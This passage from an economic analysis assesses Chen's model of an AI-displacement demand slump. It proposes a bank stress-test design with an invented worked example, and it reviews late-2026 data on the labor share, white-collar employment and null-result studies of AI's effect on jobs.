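Recent figures also conflict with the formula. Altiorem reports that the labor share in American businesses outside farming fell to 54.1 percent in early 2026, already below Chen's starting point. Under the formula, that decline would lower velocity by 2 to 3 percent. But velocity rose from 1.390 to 1.411 in the year to the first quarter, according to the St. Louis Fed. One year of data is weak evidence, since changes in the money stock can easily hide an effect that small.

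### What a late response costs

Chen's last main result is that government transfers prevent the crisis completely only if they keep pace with the fall in the labor share throughout. He sets the depth of the crisis proportional to that fall minus the transfers that have arrived so far, and transfers arrive after a delay.

The longer the government takes to replace workers' lost pay, the further consumption falls short. Suppose the labor share falls steadily by 1.9 points a year, as it does at first in the rapid scenario, and the government eventually replaces every lost dollar of pay by taxing owners. If its payments run half a year behind, workers' income is short by about 1 percent of output at any time, and consumption by about 0.7 percent. If they run two years behind, the consumption gap is about 2.7 percent of output. That gap would keep widening if displacement sped up.

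In Chen's simulations of the rapid scenario, transfers of 10 percent of output with a half-year delay keep the labor share above 40 percent. With transfers of 3 percent and a delay of more than two years, the labor share falls by over 40 percent, which would leave it below 34 percent of income. With no policy response, it falls toward zero. He concludes that the depth of the crisis depends on policy and is not technologically inevitable.

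The comparison can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of spending, because the successful policy is both faster and more than three times as large. The result also overlaps with his figures for doing nothing. Elsewhere he gives a fall of 20 to 40 percent for the rapid scenario without any policy, which would leave the labor share between 34 and 45 percent.

A larger difficulty is that transfers don't count as wages. If the government sends a displaced accountant $30,000, her spending recovers, but the labor share doesn't. In the labor-share equation, transfers can help only by reducing how far sales fall short of what firms expected, so once firms have learned to expect weak sales, transfers have no effect on the labor share. They would still let people buy things, which is what matters here, and a simulation of total spending would show that better than one of the labor share.

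The argument for preparing early doesn't depend on the spiral. Chen expects new transfers to take one to three years, and retraining or a shorter workweek to take three to ten. Interest-rate cuts and existing benefits can act within six months, but he doubts they would be enough for workers whose occupations have disappeared. His range for transfers looks pessimistic for an obvious crisis, since the 2008 payments began less than five months after the recession did. It may be about right for a hiring freeze, which could last a year before Congress agreed there was a problem.

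## What should a stress test for this risk contain?

Chen's simulation tracks the labor share and total consumption. Bank supervisors' stress tests instead measure the capital of individual banks. Supervisors invent a severe recession, estimate how many borrowers would stop paying, and check whether each bank could absorb the losses and keep lending. The same method would work for AI displacement, but it would need a different scenario.

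### From a scenario to a loan loss

The Federal Reserve's 2025 scenario was typical. Unemployment rose to 10 percent, GDP fell by almost 8 percent, house prices fell by a third and share prices by half, while short-term interest rates dropped nearly to zero. The Fed fed these figures into models that estimate the loss on each type of loan:

loss = amount owed × chance of default × share lost in a default.

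Unemployment mainly affects the chance that a mortgage borrower defaults, and house prices mainly affect the share of the loan that the bank then loses. Suppose a bank has lent $100 billion to people who each put 20 percent down. One of them owes $400,000 on a $500,000 house. If that borrower defaults after the house's price has fallen by 33 percent, and selling it costs 6 percent of the sale price, the bank recovers about $315,000 and loses 21 percent of the loan. If 6 percent of all the borrowers default with similar losses, the bank loses about $1.3 billion.

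Supervisors then add up a bank's losses on all its loans and investments, allow for its earnings, and compare its remaining capital with the legal minimum. In the 2025 test, 22 large banks lost about $550 billion, and all stayed above the minimum. Banks passed easily again in June 2026, which led Vigna (2026), in *Stress testing the stress tests*, to wonder whether the tests are stressful enough.

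### Growth with falling salaries

A stress test with a harsher recession would still leave out the early years of the CitriniResearch scenario. In those years, nominal GDP grows at a mid-to-high single-digit rate, output per hour rises faster than at any time since the 1950s, and profits set records, while professionals move into badly paid work.

| | Usual stress scenario | Early years of AI displacement |
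|---|---|---|
| Output | Falls sharply | Grows |
| Profits and share prices | Collapse | May rise |
| Unemployment | Rises to about 10% | May barely change |
| Pay of high earners | Not specified | Falls for many |
| Short-term interest rates | Fall to near zero | May stay high |
| House prices | Fall nationwide | Fall first where office jobs disappear |

The unemployment rate doesn't count people like the product manager who becomes a driver. If a bank's model predicts defaults from unemployment and house prices, it will forecast almost no extra losses on loans like hers until house prices in her city fall. Economists estimated those models from past downturns, which rarely combined pay losses for high earners with growing output and profits.

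The usual scenario may understate the strain on companies with floating-rate loans, because it assumes that interest rates fall to near zero. The Fed's test also covers only about two years of losses, whereas displacement could continue for a decade. And it covers only large banks, although private credit funds and life insurers would take some of the first losses.

Banks that can survive 10 percent unemployment have capital that can absorb losses of any kind, so the usual stress tests give some protection against this risk too. But the tests give less assurance about loans to the safest borrowers, because banks hold the least capital against those loans.

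### Which models could supply the scenario?

Economists have several kinds of model that could produce consistent paths for pay, prices and output, but none covers the whole chain from layoffs to failing lenders.

| Type of model | What it includes | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky prices and unequal households | Weak demand, central banks, people who can't borrow | Failing lenders, individual loan contracts |
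| Overlapping generations | Saving over a lifetime, effects on future workers | Unemployment from weak demand, defaults |
| Agent-based models with complete accounts | Individual households, firms, banks and their debts | People who plan far ahead; firm evidence for many behavioral rules |
| Job search | Time spent looking for work, bargaining over pay | Mortgages, company debt |

Models with sticky prices assume that firms change their prices slowly, so demand can fall short. Adding unequal households to these models changes how well policy works. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) builds such a model with AI capital and two countries. It cites a 2018 finding by Kaplan and colleagues that when a central bank changes interest rates, at most 10 to 20 percent of the response in consumption comes from people changing when they spend because the return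 on saving has changed. The rest comes through changes in jobs, pay and profits. A rate cut might therefore do less for consumption if AI lets firms meet the additional demand without hiring.

Models with only one type of household can also make rising interest rates look safer than they are. In these models, firms respond to more expensive capital by replacing machines with workers, which produces an employment boom a few years later. Ferlaino (2026), in *The Dampened Automation Buffer*, separates households that share in profits from workers who don't, and finds that firms then switch back to human labor much less. A stress test based on the simpler models might therefore overestimate hiring.

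The two-sector model by Brault and colleagues includes both AI that makes workers more productive and AI that replaces them. Slides by Brault compare the two when each raises the affected sector's potential output by the same amount. Even AI that only helps workers can cause unemployment, because firms pass on their lower costs slowly. For example, if each worker produces 3 percent more but slow price cuts raise sales by only 1 percent, firms need about 2 percent fewer workers. This unemployment disappears in the model if prices adjust freely, so a stress test needs to specify how quickly prices fall as well as how far. The slides cover only the immediate effect, not how it changes over several years.

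A stress test has to specify who does the saving, because automation can do harm through too little saving or too much. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff, LaGarda and Sachs, 2015) uses an overlapping-generations model, in which young workers save for old age and retired people spend what they saved. Programmers write code that lasts, so the stock of code eventually replaces much of their own work. As wages fall, young people save less, and later generations inherit less capital. Better technology can then make people poorer in the long run. The slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model has nearly the opposite cause, because rich owners want to save more than firms will invest.

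A more recent model of this kind, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), shows why the labor share alone is a poor starting point for estimating defaults. AI's effect on wages and the labor share depends on *σ*, which measures how readily firms replace people with AI when AI gets cheaper. The labor share falls if *σ* is above 1, but the average wage falls only if *σ* is above 1/*α*, where *α* is the share of income going to ordinary capital. If *α* is a third, the average wage rises for any *σ* below 3. In the baseline, 10 percent more AI capital raises wages but lowers the labor share by about 1 percent, for instance from 56 to 55.4 percent of income. Borrowers would on average find their payments easier to make, so a lender would need to know which occupations lost pay.

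Agent-based models simulate many households, firms and banks that follow rules of behavior. The best ones for this purpose also include complete accounts, so one party's payment is always another's receipt and every debt is somebody's asset. Laura Carvalho and Corrado Di Guilmi (2020) used this approach in *Technological unemployment and income inequality*. They found that technological unemployment can destabilize the economy, that a larger profit share worsens the damage from unequal incomes, and that how well policy worked depended strongly on the behavior they assumed. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) draws on the same research.

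Occhipinti, Prodan and colleagues (2024), in *The recessionary pressures of generative AI*, drew a similar chain of cause and effect without simulating it. They propose that demand starts to fall once firms use more than a certain amount of AI per worker, and call the resulting unsold output a "productivity overhang". Their diagram includes people who keep good jobs but spend less because they fear losing them, a group lenders could easily overlook. The paper can help designers choose what to include in a stress test, but they would need another source for the numbers because it doesn't estimate the threshold.

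The job-search model in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026) gives one possible adoption speed. In the model, AI could triple output per worker and reduce employment by 23 percent, with half of the job losses in the first five years, or about 2.3 percent of jobs a year over that period. Total output would eventually more than double, so the model combines growth with job losses, a combination that bank tests leave out. Employment can also grow in the model, and small changes in expectations can move the economy between paths, so the 23 percent loss works better as a severe case than as a central estimate.

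### The IMF's two futures

In December 2025, the IMF held the exercise that Barhoumi and colleagues describe. About 30 of its staff and 15 outside experts, including people from the Federal Reserve Board and Google DeepMind, discussed two five-year scenarios in small groups. Both scenarios assumed that AI would match human experts within five years, as the heads of leading AI companies project, but they differed in how fast firms adopted AI.

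With slow adoption, regulation and public resistance hold AI back, and investors lose faith in data centers in 2027. With fast or "runaway" adoption, AI displaces workers across the economy, and more households default. The groups expected pressure on banks with a lot of consumer credit. They also noted that the costs fall on existing workers and borrowers, while most of the gains go to new companies and heavy users of AI. This matters to every lender, because lending to the people who bear the costs gives a bank no claim on the profits of those who gain.

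Each group first assumed that governments changed nothing, then discussed what governments might do. That is a good order for a stress test because it shows how much the outcome depends on policy. But the groups didn't estimate default rates or bank losses, so the exercise can't show whether the pressure would be mild or ruinous. The IMF note recommends testing lenders against falls in asset values and heavy exposure to a few companies, and collecting data on their loans to industries sensitive to AI.

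### Do the $72 trillion losses add up?

The Predistribution Initiative, a nonprofit that works with investors on inequality, presents four scenarios in *Modeling ghost GDP*, with unemployment of 4.4, 10, 15 and 20 percent. Estimated total losses are $15–18 trillion in the mildest scenario and $62–72 trillion in the worst.

| Trillions of dollars | Mildest scenario | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|
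| Fall in share values | 13.6–17.2 | 57.4–66.0 |
| Fall in corporate bond values | 0.8 | 2.5–3.8 |
| Company debt in default | 0.3 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Household debt in default | 0.1–0.2 | 0.7–1.0 |
| **Sum of the rows above** | **14.8–18.4** | **61.6–71.9** |
| Losses of retirement savings | 5.6–7.2 | 23.9–27.9 |
| Losses of insurers | 0.4–0.6 | 1.9–2.5 |

The first four rows add up to the published totals, so those totals seem to leave out retirement savings and insurers. Leaving them out is correct because pension funds and insurers own many of the same shares and bonds. Including them would have counted the same losses twice and raised the worst case to between $87 trillion and $102 trillion.

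Adding company defaults to the fall in bond values still counts some losses twice, because bond prices fall partly in response to expected defaults. Household defaults are also partly counted in the fall in bank shares. And lenders usually recover part of a debt in default, so counting all of it overstates the loss. But these problems hardly affect the total, because shares account for more than 90 percent of it.

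The fall in share values is much harder to defend. In the worst scenario, shares lose 83 to 96 percent of their value while GDP falls 11.5 percent. American shares lost nearly 90 percent between 1929 and 1932, but output fell by about a quarter in the Great Depression.

The Initiative's director, Delilah Rothenberg, explains in ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* that the figures "are not forecasts" and exclude firms' gains from AI to isolate the effect of lost pay. Excluding those gains has a large effect on share prices. In the mildest scenario, there are no net job losses, but 16 million people move into insecure work and lose about $10,000 a year each, or $160 billion in total. If employers kept all of that as profit, it would add about $3 trillion to share values at 19 times earnings. A stress test has to count both this gain and the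 weaker sales that could outweigh it.

The paper's tax calculation is more useful. A 3 percent tax on $3 trillion of AI revenue would raise $90 billion, enough to replace at most 35 percent of the lost consumption in the mildest scenario and 3 percent in the worst. A test that includes a policy response therefore has to specify how large the response is.

### What supervisors have tested

The Bank of England has come closest to a test of AI's economic effects. Its current system-wide exercise covers banks, asset managers and investors together, which suits a risk that starts outside banks. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, describes a scenario in which a global supply and geopolitical shock causes a deep recession, AI companies lose value and AI develops more slowly. This scenario is nearer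 to an AI bust than to abundance.

In October, officials were considering AI as the subject of the next system-wide exercise but had not decided. They were reportedly worried about a share bubble, cyberattacks and AI trading agents all selling at once. The Bank will also include advanced AI in a 2027 test, but that test will examine how firms would cope with cyberattacks and disrupted services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

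Other central banks have focused on similar dangers. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warned that AI share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations, that AI companies are taking on more debt, and that circular financing makes the real demand for AI hard to judge. It also considered how weaker demand for labor could strain vulnerable households, a group that does not usually include professionals with excellent credit scores. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's rate-setters pointed to the risk of an AI bubble the same month.

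As of early December 2026, none of the three central banks seems to have published a test in which AI succeeds and professionals can't pay their debts. This is understandable, since an investment bust has many precedents and supervisors can already measure AI companies' debts.

### A usable design

A test of displacement needs seven sets of assumptions, each with a path over at least five years.

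| Assumption | What to specify |
|---|---|
| Adoption speed | Workers displaced each year, by occupation and region |
| Pay losses | Time out of work, and pay in the next job |
| Prices | Which goods get cheaper, by how much and how soon |
| Investment | Data centers and other projects separately |
| Policy | Interest rates and government payments, with their delays |
| Borrowers' debts | Each borrower's occupation, income, savings, payments and home equity |
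| Lenders' response | How losses change the amount and price of new loans |

These assumptions have to fit together, so that every dollar cut from wages appears somewhere else. Supervisors could then vary one assumption at a time to see which matters most. They should include a case in which prices fall quickly and investment booms, because with only adverse cases they can't tell whether the economy would absorb the displacement.

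The debts are the hardest part to measure. Lenders know a borrower's income and job on the day they make a loan, but often not five years later. Tax or payroll agencies could match current pay and occupation to anonymous credit records. Until they do, supervisors could use a sample of borrowers. The test needs data on individual households rather than averages, because the household that loses its salary may also be the one with no savings. The formula for defaults in Chen's paper showed how much this concentration raises risk.

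### An illustrative pass

The following country and all its numbers are invented. It produces $1,000 billion a year. Two million office workers earn $100,000 each, and eight million other workers earn $45,000.

In the mild case, employers displace 5 percent of the original office workforce each year for two years, or 200,000 people. In the severe case, they displace 10 percent a year, or 400,000. The displaced workers all find jobs paying $40,000, so unemployment doesn't rise at first. They cut their spending by 80 cents for each dollar of lost pay.

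In the mild case, employers pass a third of their savings to customers, who spend 85 cents of each dollar, and the rest goes to owners, who spend 35 cents. Investment rises by $2 billion. In the severe case, prices don't fall and investment drops by $6 billion. The last column adds government payments, funded by borrowing, that replace half of the lost pay. Further rounds of lost income double the initial fall in spending in each case.

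| Billions of dollars a year | Mild | Severe | Severe, with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay lost | 12.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Displaced workers' spending | −9.6 | −19.2 | −9.6 |
| Customers' spending | +3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Owners' spending | +2.8 | +8.4 | +8.4 |
| Investment | +2.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| First gap in spending | −1.4 | −16.8 | −7.2 |
| Gap after further rounds | −2.8 | −33.6 | −14.4 |

The test next adds the workers' debts. Half of the displaced workers have mortgages, which average $300,000 on homes they bought with 20 percent down. Sixty percent of these borrowers have a year's savings or a partner's salary. In the mild case, 5 percent of that group and 20 percent of the other borrowers default, so 11,000 families stop paying. House prices in their cities fall 10 percent, but selling the homes still covers the loans.

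In the severe case, house prices fall 25 percent, so selling a home no longer covers the mortgage, and both default rates double. There are also twice as many borrowers, so 44,000 families default. Lenders lose 12 percent of each defaulted loan, a total of $1.6 billion. With the government payments, house prices fall only 15 percent, default rates stay at their mild-case levels, and lenders lose almost nothing on mortgages.

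The lenders also hold $40 billion of loans to software and office-service companies. A tenth of these loans default in the mild case and a quarter in the other two. Lenders recover half of the defaulted amount, so they lose $2 billion in the mild case and $5 billion in each of the others. Payments to workers don't reduce these losses, because the companies' customers have canceled their subscriptions.

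Finally, losses reduce new lending. Suppose lenders cut lending by $10 for each dollar of capital they lose, and $1 of that $10 would have paid for new goods within the year.

| Billions of dollars | Mild | Severe | Severe, with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders' losses | 2.0 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Spending lost through tighter credit, after further rounds | −4.0 | −13.2 | −10.0 |
| Total fall in spending | −6.8 | −46.8 | −24.4 |
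| Fall as a share of original output | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.4% |

A full test would feed the lower spending back into layoffs, house prices and defaults, and repeat the calculation until the totals stopped changing. It would also compare spending with potential output, which AI would have raised.

Even one pass through the test shows that better evidence about lenders would help most. In the mild case, tighter credit causes more than half of the total fall in spending, so the result depends heavily on a guess about how lenders would behave. If lenders replaced their lost capital by selling new shares and kept lending, spending would fall by only 0.3 percent of output.

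### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, supervisors choose the failure first and work back to the events that could cause it. This method suits AI displacement because nobody knows how likely a given adoption speed is.

Suppose the lenders in the invented country have $10 billion of capital above their legal minimum. Defaults on half of their company loans would use it up, even with no mortgage losses. If only a quarter of the company loans defaulted, lenders would have to lose $5 billion on mortgages to use up the rest. With house prices down 25 percent, that would require 70 percent of the displaced borrowers in the severe case to default, which is hard to believe. With prices down 40 percent, it would require 28 percent to default, not far above the 22 percent who already do in the severe case.

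A supervisor who saw these results would first examine the company loans and then check whether widespread forced sales could lower house prices by 40 percent in cities with many office workers.

The European Central Bank (ECB) used this method for geopolitical risk in 2026 and drew lessons in *Preparing for the unknown* (2026). The ECB asked 110 banks which geopolitical events could reduce their main capital ratio by 3 percentage points. Each bank had to find its own weak spot, which a single scenario written by the supervisor might have missed.

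Supervisors could put the same question to insurers and private credit funds about AI. One insurer might fail if software companies lost a fifth of their subscribers, while another might fail only if data centers also stood empty. A lender could make itself look safe by naming a very unlikely event, so supervisors would have to compare the answers and use the most plausible scenarios in ordinary stress tests of all the firms.

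## What do the data show so far?

American firms as a whole had little trouble selling what they made in late 2026. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the federal Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Combined consumer spending and private fixed investment, a good guide to underlying private demand, grew at 5.8 percent.

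BEA also estimates gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earned from the same production, which grew 4.4 percent. The two totals should match, but BEA estimates them from different records, so their close agreement makes the strong growth more believable.

| Measure | Latest figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +4.3%, annual rate | Third quarter |
| Consumer spending plus private fixed investment | +5.8%, annual rate | Third quarter |
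| Output per hour | +2.1% over a year | Third quarter |
| Employee pay and benefits | 49.6% of gross domestic income | Third quarter |
| Consumer spending after inflation | No change over a month | October |
| Personal saving | 4.1% of disposable income | October |
| Consumer prices | +3.8% over a year | October |
| Unemployment | 4.1% | October |

Growth will probably slow. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter, for both output and private demand. According to BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026), personal income rose 0.7 percent in October, but consumer spending was flat after inflation. Households saved more instead, raising the saving rate from 3.6 to 4.1 percent in a month, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). One such month means little, and 4.1 percent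 is still low by past standards.

Inflation is also hard to reconcile with a general shortage of demand, which usually slows price increases. Prices excluding food and energy were 3.3 percent higher than a year earlier. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, prices can rise while employment falls in the first years of automation, but unemployment has stayed low.

### How much of the growth is data centers?

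BEA first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. Brown attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment, including software and the AI build-out. But data centers account for little of the country's output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building them had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

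The contribution is small because most of the money pays for imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center, and $70 million of that buys chips and equipment made abroad. Investment rises by $100 million, but GDP rises by only $30 million because imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated.

Imports also make AI investment a weaker replacement for lost wages. By the earlier calculation, AI investment would have to triple to fill the gap in CitriniResearch's scenario, but that counted every dollar as spending on American output. If only 30 cents of each dollar stays in the country, AI investment would have to grow about eightfold. (Some of the lost consumption would have gone on imports too, so the true figure is somewhat lower.)

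Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". If firms were replacing people with AI on a large scale, output per hour should grow faster, because the same output would take fewer paid hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a rise of 2.1 percent over the year, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. Quarterly figures vary more. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports a first estimate of 3.6 percent growth at an annual rate, with labor costs per unit of output falling 0.7 percent. Together these figures imply that hourly pay rose by about 2.9 percent, so workers earned more per hour but received a smaller share of what they produced.

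### A record low for the labor share

The labor share fits the slump argument better than any other official figure. In nonfarm businesses, it fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That is the lowest since the series began in 1947. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) compares it with 53.7 percent one quarter earlier and 63.9 percent at the start of 2000.

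A broader measure covers employees in the whole economy. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* puts their pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That leaves 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, the milestone in the headline of Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). This measure is lower than the first partly because it excludes self-employed people's earnings from their own work, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates and includes in the first.

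The labor share in nonfarm business has fallen by 11 points since 2000. That is slightly more than in CitriniResearch's scenario, but the fall took 26 years instead of a few. Most of it came before firms used much generative AI. Chen's starting figure, based on data for 2024, was 56 percent.

The labor share has fallen by about 3 points since then, as much as the drop that causes the slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model, yet output has grown. That counts against any claim that a lower labor share must reduce output. It doesn't refute the model, because output in the model falls only if interest rates stay too high.

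The drop in the labor share also doesn't show that AI has replaced workers. A chipmaker that doubles its profit lowers the national labor share even if nobody loses a job. Corporate profits rose 22.8 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026 (Batten, 2026, *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged*). BEA estimates that they rose by another $206 billion, at an annual rate, in the third quarter.

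Chen's measure of Ghost GDP would have given a false alarm in the spring. The labor share fell from 53.7 to 52.8 percent in a single quarter, which means output grew about 1.7 percentage points more than labor income. But Batten reports that consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the same quarter.

### Missing office jobs

American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. These figures come from *1m+ missing jobs*, an Axios article on a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US. The report finds that white-collar employment is 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. It attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. Chen expects displacement to begin with this kind of hiring freeze.

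The size of the gap depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. Many technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, so some slowdown was likely anyway. The decline also began about a year after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates and only weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, so AI can hardly have caused the first part of it.

If each missing job would have paid $80,000, the lost pay would be $120 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of GDP. The true loss is smaller, because many of the people who would have held these jobs found other work.

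Studies of young workers offer stronger evidence of an AI effect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (revised August 2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, uses payroll records from ADP. It finds that among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 19 percent behind employment in less exposed ones. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau compared industries instead of occupations and found a relative decline of 12.4 percent for ages 22 to 24 by the spring of 2025.

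Chen, the author of the stress test, reviews this research with Shuchen Meng in the paper that replaced it. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, give several reasons for caution:

- The Stanford gap shrinks after allowing for education, and part of it appeared before generative AI.
- Tucker attributes up to a quarter of his decline to monetary policy.
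- Young workers in the same kinds of jobs also fell behind during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009.
- In Denmark, the decline is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage employees to use AI.

The Danish result is the hardest to reconcile with the AI explanation, since those workplaces should have the least need for beginners. A study of software engineers also links adoption of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to more entry-level hiring. In support of the AI explanation, the Stanford researchers found that the decline becomes statistically detectable in 2024 after adjusting for differences between firms, and that exposed occupations don't seem unusually sensitive to interest rates. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody has established how much.

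People in their early twenties earn too little for this to noticeably weaken total spending. The finding matters more as a possible sign of what experienced workers will face.

### What the null results rule out

Studies that cover workers of all ages mostly find no clear effect. McCrory of Anthropic reported in July that unemployment had not risen among people whose tasks Claude often automates, relative to people in less exposed jobs. He added that job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, according to Lichtenberg. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, also found no clear decline in employment in exposed occupations. McCrory expects no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI within a year, because AI's abilities are uneven and no occupation consists entirely of tasks that Claude handles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that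 AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

A study may find no effect because there is none or because its estimate is too imprecise to detect one, so Meng and Chen asked how large an effect the data still allow. They start from surveys in which employed Americans used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their work hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their total work hours. An hour with AI therefore saves roughly 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes.

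They then assume that employment in an occupation changes by

change in log employment = −*q* × share of work time done with AI.

For small changes, the left side is close to the percentage change. Meng and Chen use the term "full conversion" for the case where every saved hour becomes an hour of lost employment. In that case, *q* is about 0.36, and an occupation that uses AI for 10 percent of its hours loses about 3.6 percent of its jobs.

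They used the government's monthly household survey to re-estimate two well-known comparisons, one following the Budget Lab's method and the other an earlier study by Chandar. The table shows their results converted to percentages.

| Comparison | Employment in exposed occupations, relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Highest *q* the data allow | *q* under full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
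| Budget Lab method, 2022–2026 | +1.3% | −4.9% to +7.9% | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Chandar's method, 2022–2025 | +0.6% | −4.8% to +6.5% | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Under full conversion, exposed occupations in the first comparison should have fallen about 4.5 percent behind. The interval extends slightly past that, so the data can't rule out full conversion.

The estimates are too imprecise to rule out that AI has destroyed those jobs, but they aren't evidence that it has. Both central estimates are slightly positive, and the intervals allow for gains as large as the losses.

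The result is also borderline. In one version, which removes the 2015–2019 trend, Meng and Chen could at first exclude full conversion using 499 simulated samples, but could no longer do so when they used almost two million. They acknowledge that they chose several settings after seeing results.

Their calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure. Across 22 broad occupation groups, the time people spend using AI rises much less steeply than that, at under a quarter of the assumed rate. If the same held for individual occupations, which Meng and Chen say it may not, full conversion would leave a gap of only about 1 percent, far too small for these surveys to detect.

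Unemployment figures have similar limits. Anthropic's method can detect only gaps of about one percentage point or more between exposed and other workers. Meng and Chen estimate a rise of 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.58. The household survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who can't find a first job as a paralegal isn't counted as an unemployed paralegal.

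Full conversion would so far mean losing 1.4 to 2.2 percent of work hours, or roughly 2 to 3.5 million jobs. That would hurt, but it is far less than the displacement in CitriniResearch's story. The loss would grow if people used AI for more of their work.

### Chen's early wage evidence

Chen compared 22 occupation groups between 2019 and 2023 and found slower pay growth in the more exposed occupations. The coefficient relating pay growth to exposure was −6.53.

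He then ran the same regression for 2015 to 2019, when generative AI could not have affected wages, and got −3.86. A relationship about three-fifths as large as the later one therefore already existed. The change between the periods was −2.68 (*p* = 0.14). If the relationship had stayed the same, a change at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in seven, so the evidence for any effect of AI is weak.

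Even a clearer change would have a good explanation other than AI. Pay rose unusually fast for low-wage workers after the pandemic, and low-wage jobs in restaurants and warehouses have little exposure to AI. With only 22 groups, a regression can't easily separate that rise from an effect of AI on office pay.

### Eleven predictions

Chen also listed eleven predictions and the data that could contradict each one. The table groups the predictions and compares them with evidence through early December 2026, including figures from earlier sections.

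| Area | Prediction | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment rises or pay stagnates in exposed occupations | Undecided | No clear rise in unemployment, but Apollo finds slower pay growth since 2023 |
| Jobs | Employers raise credential requirements in exposed jobs | Undecided | Requirements also rose after 2008, without generative AI |
| Jobs | New work fails to keep up with displacement | Undecided | Unemployment is low, but white-collar jobs have declined |
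| Spending | High earners lead a fall in consumption | Not met | The top fifth's spending grew 4% in the year to March, while everyone else's was flat |
| Spending | The velocity of money falls while GDP grows | Not met | Velocity rose in the year to early 2026 |
| Prices | Prices in exposed industries fall too little to make up for lower pay | Undecided | Overall inflation doesn't separate these industries from others |
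| Company revenue | Software sold per user loses revenue | Undecided | Software shares fell, but that is not a measure of sales |
| Company revenue | Cheaper payment methods reduce card fees | Not met | Stablecoin payments in 2025 were under 4% of card spending |
| Credit | Software loans fail, and private valuations lag behind public prices | Undecided | Bad loans have increased, mostly outside software |
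| Credit | Prime mortgages go bad in technology centers | Undecided | Late payments have risen mainly in low-income areas |
| AI progress | AI improves faster than the economy can create new work | Met | By METR's measure of task length, growth is far above Chen's threshold |

The data support only one prediction, and it is about the technology rather than the economy. A different measure of AI could reverse even that result.

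Many of his tests run through 2028, so "not met" means not met so far. Some also leave a wide range of outcomes that would neither confirm nor refute his prediction. For example, he would give up the software prediction if existing customers' payments stayed above 110 percent of the previous year's. If that figure fell from 115 to 105 percent, payments would still be growing rather than collapsing as he predicts, but he would not have to give up the prediction.

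If pay fell in exposed occupations and lenders marked down loans to exposed companies, Chen would take this as a sign that the crisis had begun. But both could happen without a shortage of demand if AI made software much cheaper.

### Telling a slump from other trouble

A falling labor share is most useful for ruling out other causes of a downturn. In an ordinary recession, the labor share often rises at first because profits fall faster than pay, and an AI bust would probably have the same effect. If output and the labor share fell together while data center construction continued, displacement would be a more likely cause.

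Prices are harder to interpret. Inflation doesn't rule out a slump caused by automation, and prices may fall either because AI has made goods cheaper to produce or because people can't afford them. Comparing prices with pay helps distinguish the two cases.

The usual figures on spending by income group aren't detailed enough. A supervisor would want to separate high earners who live on salaries from those who live on investments, since job displacement hurts the first group and an AI bust hurts the second. Late payments by prime borrowers would appear after the change in spending.

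By these signals, the economy in late 2026 looks most like a boom, though inflation is higher and the gains are less evenly shared than in a healthy boom.

| Signal | Slump caused by displacement | Ordinary recession | AI investment bust | Healthy boom | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | Keeps falling while output weakens | Often rises at first | Probably rises as AI profits collapse | Steady, or falls while real pay grows | Record low while output grows |
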